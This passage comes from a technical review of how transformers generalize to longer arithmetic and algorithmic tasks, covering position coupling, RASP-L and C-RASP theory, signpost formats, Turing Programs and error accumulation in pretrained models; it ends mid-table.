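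This format adds no tokens and leaves the bits where they were, unlike the successful formats of Ebrahimi and colleagues, so the comparison isolates the effect of the position numbers. With the right position numbers, a transformer can carry out the standard parity scratchpad at lengths far beyond those where other encodings fail.

### Adding thirty numbers at once

For sums of many numbers, Cho and colleagues have the model write a running total. To calculate 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the text is

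057+048+096=000>750>501>102

where the totals after the equals sign are 0, 57, 105 and 201, each written backwards. Every digit gets two position numbers, and each has its own set of learned vectors.

| | 057 | 048 | 096 | 000 | 750 | 501 | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: place of the digit | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 4 3 2 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 | 2 3 4 |
| Level 2: place of the number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

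To get the last total, the model adds the third number, 096, and the third total, 501. Both have the number 3 on level 2, which marks them as the two to add. Level 1 pairs up their digits. The units digits, 6 and 5, both have the number 2 there and add up to 11, so the model writes 1 and carries 1. The next digits, 9 and 0, make 10 with the carry, so it writes 0 and carries 1 again. The last digits, 0 and 1, make 2 with the carry.

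The models were trained on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with 1 to 10 digits each, and tested on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. An answer counts as correct only if the whole scratchpad is correct, which for the largest problems means writing 1,023 tokens without a mistake. The main model, with six layers and eight heads, had a median accuracy of at least 67.8% on every combination of digits and numbers tested. A smaller model, with two layers and two heads, reached at least 90.0% on every combination. If errors are equally likely at every token, 90% accuracy over 1,023 tokens means that about 99.99% of individual tokens are correct.

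The most useful part of the experiment is what happened when the team took away one of the two ingredients.

| | No scratchpad | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE or FIRE | near zero outside the trained range | barely solves 13 numbers of 12 digits |
| Position coupling | near zero outside the trained range | at least 67.8% up to 30 numbers of 30 digits |

The version with coupling but no scratchpad used only one level of coupling, since it had no running totals to match. Coupling and the scratchpad are each of little use alone. Without running totals, a model adding 30 numbers must read 30 digits to produce one digit of the answer, and it must read more as the count of numbers grows. With running totals, the model always adds two digits and a carry, but without coupling it still has to find those two digits among hundreds.

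The attention maps are consistent with this account. On sums of eleven numbers, a FIRE model without a scratchpad attended to eleven places at once for each digit. In a coupled one-layer model with a scratchpad, each head mostly attended to one digit in the question and one in the scratchpad. The team also proved that a single layer with four heads can do this task with vectors whose size grows only logarithmically with the numbers of digits and summands. Two of the heads do the jobs described above for ordinary addition, and the others detect when a running total ends and when the whole answer ends. In practice, one-layer models with four heads did well. Those with only two heads could add more numbers than in training but failed as soon as the numbers had more digits.

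Other details of the set-up mattered less. Without zero-padding, accuracy fell moderately but remained reasonable below 25 digits. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to 10 million examples made no significant difference. Training on longer problems did extend the range of lengths the model could handle.

### Multiplication in two stages

Multiplication is harder because every digit of one number interacts with every digit of the other. Cho and colleagues split the work in the way pupils do, first multiplying by one digit at a time and then adding the results. For 37 × 925 = 34,225, the text is

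37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243

The first stage holds the products 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 074 and 37 × 9 = 333, written backwards. The second holds the running totals 185, 925 and 34,225, where each new product moves one place to the left before the model adds it. The digits need three kinds of position number:

| Level | Tokens that share a number |
|---|---|
| 1 | A digit of 37 and the digits in the same place of every product |
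| 2 | A digit of 925, all digits of the product it produces and all digits of the matching running total |
| 3 | Digits of equal value in the products and running totals, after the shift to the left |

After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. With the same scratchpad, NoPE and FIRE models had some success on pairs of 12-digit numbers but none beyond that. Without a scratchpad, the models did not master even the trained sizes with any encoding. McLeish and colleagues' looped models had learned to multiply numbers of those sizes without a scratchpad, and Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to implementation details.

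These results weaken the argument that *Faith and Fate* drew from GPT-3's failure on larger multiplications. Small transformers can solve multiplications well beyond the sizes they were trained on if the steps come with position numbers that mark which digits belong together. They are still less reliable at multiplication than at addition.

### Who keeps the place

One objection is that the designer has solved part of the problem for the model. Someone who knows how to add has worked out which digits belong together and written that into the position numbers. When the model writes its answer, the surrounding program also supplies the position number of each new token. In the parity scratchpad, this number works like a loop counter that runs outside the network. In *Position as Probability*, Lee (2025) calls such methods "hand-crafted supervision" and argues that they fail when the pattern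 of matching tokens changes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge in both of their papers that coupling requires a task whose structure is known.

But the position numbers contain no digits or carries. The model still has to learn from the examples alone which numbers to look up, how to combine the digits it finds and when to stop. The failure of coupling without a scratchpad also shows that good position numbers don't make up for steps that are too large. The designer supplies only the addressing, so these models' success is strong evidence that addressing was the main obstacle for models that had the same written steps but lacked the position numbers.

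Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for this in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They proved that an idealized form of attention generalizes to longer inputs under two main conditions. Each prediction must depend on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another. Long sums and parity strings violate the second condition. Position coupling restores it by letting tokens that are far apart in the text have equal or neighbouring position numbers.

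### Letting the model find the numbers

The same paper uses predictive position coupling, in which the transformer assigns some of the position numbers itself. In ordinary coupling, a program must assign every written token's position number in advance, which is impossible if the number depends on the input. Predictive position coupling gives the transformer a second output, so that at each step it predicts both the next token and that token's position number. Both go back in as input for the following step.

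In the main test, the model receives a list of variable assignments and a starting variable, and must follow the chain of assignments for two to five jumps, writing down each stop. Where it must look next depends on what it has just found, so a program that supplied the position numbers would be doing part of the task. Golowich and colleagues report good results on inputs up to three times as long as those in training, counting an output as correct only if every token and position number was right. Results were much worse without the coupling, or without both the coupling and the scratchpad.

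In a variation on the parity task, the model wrote down only every second, third or fourth running parity, so each step had to combine more bits. All versions were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but those with smaller steps did better on longer strings, even though they had to get more tokens right.

These models track their own position as they write, but this answers only half of the objection, because the training data still contains the correct position numbers, which someone had to devise.

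Lee removes those labels as well. The system, called PRISM, learns a position for each token from the text alone. It does not commit to one number but maintains a probability *h*ₜ(*i*) for every possible position *i* at token *t*. After each token, a small recurrent network estimates how likely the position is to go back to zero (probability *r*), move up by one (*u*), move down by one (*w*) or stay the same (*s*). For positions above 1, the update is

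*h*ₜ₊₁(*i*) = (1 − *r*) [ *s* *h*ₜ(*i*) + *u* *h*ₜ(*i* − 1) + *w* *h*ₜ(*i* + 1) ],

and the probability of a reset goes to the positions 0 and 1. A sharpening step then keeps the distribution from blurring over many tokens. The token's position vector is the average of the usual sine and cosine vectors, weighted by these probabilities. If the network learned to reset at every plus sign and move up by one at every digit, it would reproduce the Abacus numbering without anyone having specified it.

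According to Lee, PRISM extends written-out addition and multiplication from 10 digits to more than 30, with every token of the scratchpad correct. Position coupling extends addition further, but PRISM needs no labels for matching digits. PRISM is not a plain transformer, because its recurrent network carries a state from token to token. Each task also requires a new model trained from scratch.

Large pretrained models mostly use rotary encoding, and engineers often extend their range by slowing the rotations, a technique called position interpolation. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) explains why interpolation cannot replace coupling. Interpolation helps if the distances between related tokens grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is roughly true of natural language. In arithmetic, the model must find one particular digit, and squeezing the positions together makes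 neighbouring digits harder to tell apart.

Coupled numbers can work alongside rotary encoding. Cho and colleagues rotated queries and keys according to coupled numbers in a 12-layer model trained on sums of up to 40 digits. It generalized much better up to 100 digits than a model with ordinary rotary encoding, which failed immediately past 40. McLeish and colleagues also improved a rotary model on longer sums by adding Abacus embeddings, but they trained it only on arithmetic and did not test it on natural language. A general model that used their method would need a separate token for every digit and would have to read and write all its numbers backwards. They suggest a simple text-replacement rule could handle this.

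## Which written formats can be learned for every length

Position coupling changes the position numbers attached to the written steps but leaves the steps alone. The opposite approach keeps an ordinary position encoding and redesigns the steps so that each one needs only operations that attention can carry out in the same way at every length. On this view, most failures on longer inputs come from the layout of the scratchpad, not from the transformer or the algorithm. The view is only useful with a test that separates good layouts from bad ones before anyone trains a model. Zhou and colleagues proposed such a test in 2023, based on a small programming language.

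### Programs that attention can run

The language is a restricted form of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 as a readable notation for what transformers compute. A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. A basic line either applies a function to each token separately or selects earlier tokens that meet a condition and combines their values, as an attention head does. Programs have no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

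Some RASP programs are unlikely to emerge from training. One might divide a token's index by two to find the middle of the text. Weights that do this exist for any one length, but another length may need different weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined RASP-L, or "learnable RASP". Its values are small whole numbers, so a network can memorize any function of them as a table. A program can check which of two indices is larger and move one place forward or back, but it cannot add, subtract or divide indices.

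A RASP-L program can sort a list of different numbers in one line, by outputting the smallest token in the text that is larger than the current one. The obvious programs for the standard parity scratchpad are not valid RASP-L. The next bit lies *n* tokens back, and a program cannot subtract *n* from an index. It also cannot match the fifth parity with the fifth bit, because RASP-L does not allow comparing the results of two separate counts.

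The conjecture of Zhou and colleagues is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. Realizability: a single transformer, with one set of weights, can produce the right next token for inputs of every length.
2. Simplicity: a short RASP-L program can express this computation.
3. Diversity: the training examples are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

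The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the examples. Its third condition therefore rules out training data that a shortcut would also fit, such as random sums, in which long chains of carries are rare.

Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on a task where other notions of simplicity lead to a different prediction. The model receives 20 bits and must answer 1 only if all are ones. In training, the last five bits were always ones, while the first 15 could include zeros. A learner seeking the mathematically simplest function of the bits would ignore the last five, since they never vary. In RASP-L, searching the whole text for a zero takes one line, and leaving out the last five bits would take extra code. The trained transformer answered correctly every time when the only zeros were in the last five bits.

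In a second test, the team took models that had learned to count from one number to another and fed them random numbers in place of a correct count. The models still almost always added one to the latest number, as the RASP-L program for counting does. Their mistakes were about when to stop, and models that generalized poorly often stopped too early. This fits the idea that they had learned to add one at each step, though neither test shows that a network's weights resemble the program.

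### A scratchpad that made the results worse

If the conjecture is right, writing out steps should help only when it makes each prediction simpler for attention. It can help with parity, because each written token needs only one iteration of the loop. Zhou and colleagues also chose the mode task as a case where writing out steps should hurt.

The mode of a list is its most frequent item, so the mode of a b b c b a c b is b. A three-line RASP-L program finds it by counting the copies of each token so far, finding the position with the highest count and outputting the token there. Transformers that answered directly did well on longer lists. Even when trained on lists of at most 10 items, they reached a median accuracy of 50% on lists of 60, where guessing among the list's five symbols at random would give 20%.

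The team then trained models to write intermediate steps first, in a format that seems natural to a person but has no short RASP-L program. These models were much less accurate on longer lists than models that wrote no intermediate steps, and they took much longer to train. The first format required sorting, so the team tried another that listed the symbols in order of appearance, and the result was similar.

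Accuracy on the final answer fell along with exact match, so the written steps evidently led the models away from a direct method that worked at greater lengths. A drop in exact match alone would not have been surprising, because a longer output offers more chances for error.

The conjecture also suggests an objection to *Faith and Fate*, which represented each problem as a graph of elementary operations. Such a graph depends on the machine that executes it. Sorting needs many dependent operations on an ordinary processor but only one line of RASP-L per output token. A problem whose graph is deep for an ordinary processor may therefore be shallow for a transformer, and the reverse also happens.

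The conjecture has practical limits. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable in general, so a researcher who fails to find a short one cannot be sure none exists. The conjecture also doesn't determine how far beyond the trained length a model will succeed, or how varied the training data must be.

### A language that only counts

Theorists have proved more about a simpler language called C-RASP, short for counting RASP. Its programs use true-or-false values and whole-number counts, and information moves between positions only through counting:

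*C*(*i*) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* at which *B*(*j*) is true.

A program can add, subtract and compare such counts. A transformer can do the same with a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens, because the head's output is the fraction of those tokens for which *B* is true. An extended version also lets a program refer to nearby tokens, such as the previous one.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give a parity scratchpad that obeys these rules. The model writes E (even) at the start and then a new letter only when the parity changes. For the input 0 0 1 0 1 0 0, the standard scratchpad would be E E O O E E E, while the new one is just E O E. The program for it keeps switching letters until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input. For the input 1 1 0 1:

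| Letters written so far | Ones in the input | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | E |
| 1 | 3 | O |
| 2 | 3 | E |
| 3 | 3 | O |
| 4 | 3 | stop; the answer is O (odd) |

No step reads a particular bit, so the addressing problem disappears. The hard part is now knowing when to stop. With 60 bits, about half of them ones, the text grows to about 90 tokens, and a head that attends equally to all of them must detect a difference of about 1%. This gets harder as strings grow, but the model doesn't need a new rule.

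In the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, C-RASP matched 13 of 16 outcomes on longer inputs, the best score among the seven theories. In two of the three misses, models failed at checking whether brackets nested to a limited depth match, which C-RASP can express. In the third, models succeeded at finding an earlier copy of a symbol and reporting what followed it, which C-RASP cannot express because its attention does not depend on content.

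### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

Kraus and colleagues used C-RASP to prove a limit on what scratchpads can achieve. The limit involves TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Constant depth means that the number of successive layers of gates stays the same for longer inputs. The total number of gates can grow, but no faster than some power of the input length. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

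Parity and binary addition are in TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe that evaluating nested Boolean formulas and tracking five objects through a long series of swaps both fall outside it. The tracking problem is called S5, after the mathematical group of rearrangements of five objects.

A transformer that answers in one pass cannot solve problems outside TC⁰. The new theorem shows that the same limit applies to yes-or-no problems solved with a scratchpad that C-RASP can generate, if the scratchpad has a fixed, finite vocabulary, however many steps it has. Theorists had thought that writing out steps removed this limit.

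In the proof, Alice sees the input, and Bob has to write the scratchpad without seeing it. A C-RASP program depends on the input only through a fixed number of counts and a few neighbouring tokens, so Alice only needs to send Bob those. Suppose the program uses ten counts and the input has 1,000 tokens. Each count is between 0 and 1,000 and fits into 10 bits, so all ten take about 100 bits (the neighbouring tokens multiply this by a constant). Bob can then write the entire scratchpad, even if it has a billion steps.

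In general, a message about an input of *N* tokens has a length proportional to log *N*, so the number of possible messages is at most some fixed power of *N*. A constant-depth circuit can compute the counts and then look up the final answer in a table with one row for each possible message. The circuit doesn't need to carry out Bob's steps, so the problem was already in TC⁰.

Counting swaps loses their order, which can change the result. Suppose A holds an apple, B a banana and C a cat. Swapping A with B and then B with C leaves the apple with C. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order leaves it with B, though the counts of each kind of swap are the same. A program can also count short patterns, such as one swap directly after another, but if S5 is indeed outside TC⁰, a fixed number of counts cannot preserve the order of an arbitrarily long series.

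### The gap between expressing and learning

The new theorem is consistent with the proofs by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal that written steps greatly extend what transformers can compute. Those proofs show that suitable weights exist, while the new theorem concerns the weights that a certain idealized learner would choose from a much smaller set.

Kraus and colleagues take their learner from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. It produces a series of transformers, the *n*th of which must predict every token correctly in all problems whose text is up to *n* tokens long. Among those that do, the learner prefers simple ones. Their numerical precision is finite, and the effect of position on attention can depend only on the distance between two tokens and must vanish beyond some fixed distance. The learner succeeds if, from some *n* onwards, each transformer is also correct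 on the longer texts used for testing. A person setting weights by hand can make an attention head find one exact position in a text of any length, but this learner cannot.

Kraus and colleagues prove that for any problem outside TC⁰, some schedule of increasing test lengths makes the learner fail repeatedly. The proof covers models with learned absolute positional encodings or no positional encoding, and other results suggest that the same holds for rotary encoding and ALiBi. The team also proved the result for the broader class of idealized transformers that the learner can produce, so it does not depend on C-RASP's lack of content-based look-up.

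The theorem allows for a model that trains on 30 steps and works at 60, because it guarantees failure only for some schedule, which may increase the test length much faster. Training by gradient descent also differs from the idealized learner and could do better or worse. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary, which a designer doesn't have to use.

### Signposts and records of change

To find out which formats would remove the limit, Kraus and colleagues asked what a transformer needs to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. It follows a finite table of rules that gives, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write in the cell, which way to move the head and which state to enter next.

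To write out these steps, a transformer must first identify the cell under the head. On a tape full of repeated symbols, the cell's content and neighbours are not enough to identify it, which is the same problem as copying a string with repetitions. The transformer must then find the cell's current symbol. If the head has rewritten the cell several times, the text contains several entries for it, and only the latest is current. Attention can find all the entries by their content, but choosing the latest depends on position.

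Signpost tokens solve the first problem. Each cell gets its own token from an ordered set that grows with the size of the problem, so the model can find a cell by matching its token and move to the next or previous cell by following the order. Signpost tokens generalize index hints, and both methods use a randomly chosen stretch of the set for each training example.

The second problem calls for a different kind of record. The model doesn't write a cell's new symbol alone. It writes the old and the new one together, such as 0→1, and only when the symbol changes. The current symbol then follows from counting:

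balance of *s* = (1 if the cell started with *s*, otherwise 0) + changes into *s* − changes out of *s*.

The symbol now in the cell is the only one with a balance of 1. Plain records don't let us find the current symbol by counting, because the entries 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 contain the same symbols equally often, but the latest value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

A small example is a machine that counts up in binary. Its tape has a left-end mark # in cell c3, followed by the digits 1, 1 and 0 in cells c4 to c6. The units digit comes first, so these digits stand for 3. In the state "add", the machine either turns a 1 into 0 and moves right, or turns a 0 into 1 and switches to the state "return". In "return", it moves left to the mark and then starts adding again.

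| Step | State | Cell | Symbol found | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add | c4 | 1 | 1→0 |
| 2 | add | c5 | 1 | 1→0 |
| 3 | add | c6 | 0 | 0→1 |
| 4 | return | c5 | 0 | keep |
| 5 | return | c4 | 0 | keep |
| 6 | return | c3 | # | keep |
| 7 | add | c4 | 0 | 0→1 |

For each step the model writes four tokens: the state, the cell's signpost, a separator and the record. It works out the cell's current symbol from the counts, so it does not write that symbol. At step 7, cell c4 had started with a 1 and changed once from 1 to 0. The balance of 1 is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the balance of 0 is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the cell contains 0. The model records 0→1, and the tape is now 1 0 1, which is 5 in binary.

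Kraus and colleagues proved that this format works for every Turing machine. A calculation of *N* steps takes 4*N* tokens plus the output, and the idealized learner generalizes to longer calculations. The proof requires an unlimited supply of signposts, which no real model has. But a real model's context window is also limited, and half as many signposts as the window has tokens are enough for any input that fits. Another team proved that ordinary gradient descent can learn to track permutations at greater lengths, and their proof also relies on a growing set of identifiers for the steps.

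### From 30 to 60

Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers, with 25 million parameters, from scratch on parity, Boolean formulas and S5. The models used learned absolute positions that started at random offsets. They were trained on problems up to length 30 and tested on problems up to length 60. Length is the number of bits for parity, values and operators for Boolean formulas, and swaps for S5.

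| Task | Format | Result on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | a letter for every bit | fails |
| Parity | a letter only when the parity changes | robust up to 60 |
| Boolean formulas | values only | weak |
| Boolean formulas | signposts | much better |
| S5 | full state after each swap | weak |
| S5 | full state and signposts | works up to about 1.7 times the trained length |
| S5 | signposts and records of change | best of the three |

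The parity result is the easiest to interpret because the new format adds no markers or extra information and is even shorter than the old one. The same network, trained the same way, succeeds or fails depending on which letters it writes.

In the Boolean task, the signposts name the parts of a formula and also show how to evaluate it. For *false OR NOT (false AND true)*, the annotated input numbers the parts in the order of evaluation and states which parts each operator applies to.

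| Signpost | Part | Needs | Value to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | | F |
| 1 | false | | F |
| 2 | true | | T |
| 3 | AND | 1, 2 | F |
| 4 | NOT | 3 | T |
| 5 | OR | 0, 4 | T |

Without signposts, the model writes the same values, F F T F T T, but has to parse the formula by working out the nesting from the brackets. Signposts supply that parse, so the model only has to look up earlier values and combine them. The experiment therefore shows that small transformers can combine values in formulas longer than those in training, but cannot parse these longer formulas.

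S5 was harder to train. With training problems of up to 50 swaps, only one run generalized at all, and the team suspects that the models needed more training. The team also gave signposts and some other tokens extra weight during training, and shuffled the order of the swaps in the signpost formats, so the format was not the only difference. The team reports only the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer problems.

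A simplified version of S5 gives better evidence about why the formats help. It spreads only two objects, a cat and a dog, over five places, so the same words keep recurring. The team recorded the first error in each run. Signposts greatly reduced the number of wrongly copied swaps. With signposts, the main error at greater lengths was a wrong update, in which the model copied the right swap but wrote the wrong state after it. Records of change made these errors rare too. Each remedy therefore mainly removed the kind of error it was meant to remove.

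### The same advice for pretrained models

Kraus and colleagues also tried the formats as prompts for three open models with 7, 24 and 70 billion parameters, all more than a year old at the time. Each prompt contained five worked examples, with ordinary numbers as signposts. On Boolean formulas and S5, the numbers generally improved accuracy, and the gain grew with length up to length 30, the longest tested. Part of the gain may have little to do with addressing, because without the numbers the models sometimes stopped following the requested format and so did worse than random guessing.

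To test records of change, the team gave the models a list of variable assignments and asked for the final values without written reasoning. Accuracy was much better when a comment after each reassignment stated the old and new values, such as "node_a: 9 → 0". However, such a comment also repeats the variable's name and latest value. The team did not try comments with only the new value, so the models may have benefited just from seeing the new value twice.

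### Copying the page with one edit

Turing machines also inspired an earlier format with a different way of keeping track. Hou and colleagues noted that a machine's tape after each step is a copy of the previous tape with one small change. In their Turing Programs, the model therefore rewrites the whole working state at every step and makes a small edit as it copies. For 5718 + 264, the lines are:

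| Remaining digits | Carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5718 + 264 | | |
| 571i + 26e | 1 | 2 |
| 57b + 2g | 0 | 82 |
| 5h + c | 0 | 982 |
| f + ^ | 0 | 5982 |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the two digits being added, while ^ marks a number with no digits left. In the second line, i and e are 8 and 4, which add to 12, so the model writes 2 and carries 1. The next line drops both letters and marks the next pair. The digits to add are always at the ends of the two remaining numbers, so the model never has to find a particular column, such as the 37th, in the original sum.

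It does have to copy long strings reliably, which most position encodings do not support beyond the trained length. Hou and colleagues used an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which gives some heads a sharp cut-off instead of ALiBi's gradual penalty. For a head with window *m*, the term added to the attention score of token *j* from position *i* is

*b*(*i*, *j*) = 0 if *j* > *i* − *m*, and −∞ otherwise,

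so the head attends only to the latest *m* tokens. In the addition model, six of the 16 heads in each layer had windows of one to six tokens, and the other ten had no position encoding. Together they can copy by content. The short-range heads collect the last few tokens, and a head without position encoding finds an earlier place with the same few tokens and copies the one that came next.

The team trained transformers with 150 million parameters on numbers of up to 50 digits.

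| Task | Trained up to | Tested at | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

Results varied between training runs at greater lengths, though less than in the earlier work that used index hints to reach 100 digits. The team also trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The models predicted the next tape almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as in training. But they only had to predict one step from a correct tape, so the experiment doesn't show that they could run a machine for many steps.

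The format's main weakness is repetition. If the last few tokens occur in several places with different continuations, copying by content becomes ambiguous. Hou and colleagues proved that a short RASP program can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as no string of *n* tokens repeats within the input or within the tapes the machine generates. Random digits usually meet this condition. A random 100-digit number contains about five pairs of matching three-digit strings on average, but has only about a 5% chance of containing a repeated five-digit string. A number such as 1,000,000,000,000 violates the condition. The test numbers were random, so the 98% doesn't show how the model handles numbers like this. Kraus and colleagues argue that this restriction also prevents Turing Programs from covering every algorithm, and they designed signposts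 to avoid it.

Turing Programs are also long. A 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens. The model's context held only the latest 500 tokens, or two to four lines at that length, so it soon no longer included the original sum. This does no harm because each line contains everything needed to write the next.

### Erasing finished work

Other researchers have made this forgetting the main idea. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, describe an inductive scratchpad, in which each new state depends only on the question *Q* and the latest state:

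*s*[*k*] = *g*(*Q*, *s*[*k* − 1]).

A mask hides all states before the latest one from attention, and the tokens get new position numbers at every step, as if the latest state came right after the question. The network's input therefore has the same layout at the tenth step as at the second.

The team tested this on graphs of 24 points joined in one or two rings. To determine whether two given points were connected, the model had to write down the points along the path between them. The path had 6 steps in training and 12 in testing, but the graphs were the same size, so the question contained no unfamiliar positions. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model was perfect on paths of the trained length and failed on the longer ones. With the inductive scratchpad, it also handled the longer ones. The ordinary steps had been easy to learn, since each required only a few tokens of the text, but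 the model had overfit to a particular number of steps.

The gains were smaller where each step still had to find something in a question that gets longer with the problem. Hiding old states removes distractions from the scratchpad but doesn't help the model find the 40th bit of the question. For parity, models trained on up to 30 bits worked up to 50 or 55, depending on the random seed. For addition, one format extended from 10 digits to 18, and another extended from 4 to 26 but required random extra tokens in the input.

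The longest runs come from *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*. Xu and colleagues trained a 59.5-million-parameter transformer to execute programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed that can express any computation. At each step, the model either looks up a definition or value in the text or replaces an expression with a simpler one. When a subcalculation ends, a surrounding program called PENCIL deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result, as a computer discards the local variables of a finished function.

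The training examples were single steps from random programs whose full traces had at most 128 lines. The team tested the model on programs written by people, for tasks such as binary arithmetic and logic puzzles. The longest run, a multiplication, took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit. Across all the tests, the model predicted about 225,000 steps without getting any tokens wrong.

That is the strongest evidence that a transformer can keep applying fixed rules for far more steps than its training examples contained. But it comes from a single training run, and the input to each step stayed short. The numbers had at most ten bits, and the model never had to read more than about 2,200 tokens at any step in the tests, well within the 4,096 it had trained with. PENCIL turned a long calculation into many short problems, so the model never had to find anything in a text longer than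 those it had seen.

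## The case that steps are executed but errors build up

Most of the experiments so far used models that had to learn a procedure from examples. A large pretrained model can instead receive the procedure in its prompt, in words or code. If the steps are as simple as adding two numbers, the model can usually do them already, so a failure on a long run needs another explanation.

This setting also has no known training length. An experimenter who trains a model on strings of 10 to 20 bits knows that a 21-bit string is longer than any in the training data. Developers of large commercial models rarely publish their training text, which contains code, tables and long worked solutions. Researchers therefore can't look for a sudden failure at the trained length, as Anil and colleagues did, but they can measure how accuracy falls with the number of steps and where the first mistake occurs.

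One explanation is that these models do apply the stated rule, but long runs fail because of occasional slips, early stopping or earlier mistakes left in the text. In the simplest version, each step independently has the same high probability *p* of being correct, so a run of *n* steps is perfect with probability *pⁿ*. The evidence supports part of this explanation, but many errors are less random than the simplest version implies.

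### A running sum with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. For example, if the total is 50, "river" is 12 and "stone" is −30, the model should answer 32 when the user names both words.

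The team measured the horizon length, the number of steps at which the share of runs without any mistake drops below a threshold *s*. With a constant per-step accuracy *p* and no self-correction, it is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With a threshold of 50%, a per-step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a single-step test can therefore make the horizon ten times longer.

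In the first experiment, the user named one word per turn, and seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Larger models lasted longer, although the smaller ones had the same dictionary and could do a single step just as well. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only add them.

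### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Per-step accuracy fell as the runs went on. This measure excludes mistakes inherited from earlier steps, so the later errors were new ones.

Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

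Larger models largely overcame the drop in accuracy at later turns, but not the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

Self-conditioning is hard to explain if the models simply execute the rule. Adding 12 to a wrong total is no harder than adding 12 to a right one, so earlier mistakes would not make new ones more likely in a model that only applied the rule. The team's explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The model's answer would then depend on both the rule and the pattern of its earlier answers.

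The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on, in which the model reasons in writing before each answer. These models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was right or wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right, not just to continue text. Another is that the reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the context, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The written reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which suggests that these models may have added up the whole list again each time. If so, they avoided self-conditioning by no longer relying on the running total, which isn't possible in many procedures.

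Deleting earlier turns also reduced the problem in models that did not reason in writing. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

The team then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. Models with written reasoning did far better:

| Model | Longest sum in one turn |
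|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If GPT-5 added the numbers one after another with a constant error rate, it made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. But numbers can be added in any order and in separate groups. The team acknowledges that this version of the task could in theory be parallelized, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-5 can carry out 2,176 steps that each depend on the last.

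### Procedures of up to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on procedures in which each step depends on earlier results. The prompt supplies two numbers, *S*₁ and *S*₂, and a list of instructions such as *S*₃ = *S*₁ + *S*₂ and *S*₄ = *S*₃ − *S*₂. The model must carry them out in order and return the last value. The procedures had between 5 and 95 steps, and the full test contained 55,000 problems.

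The 15 models had publicly available weights and ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The three largest were gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The smaller ones were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3, Mistral 7B, OpenThinker2, Ministral 3, Magistral Small, Sarvam-30B, Nemotron 3 Nano and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The team did not test commercial frontier models, so the averages below do not directly measure how the strongest closed systems perform.

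| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
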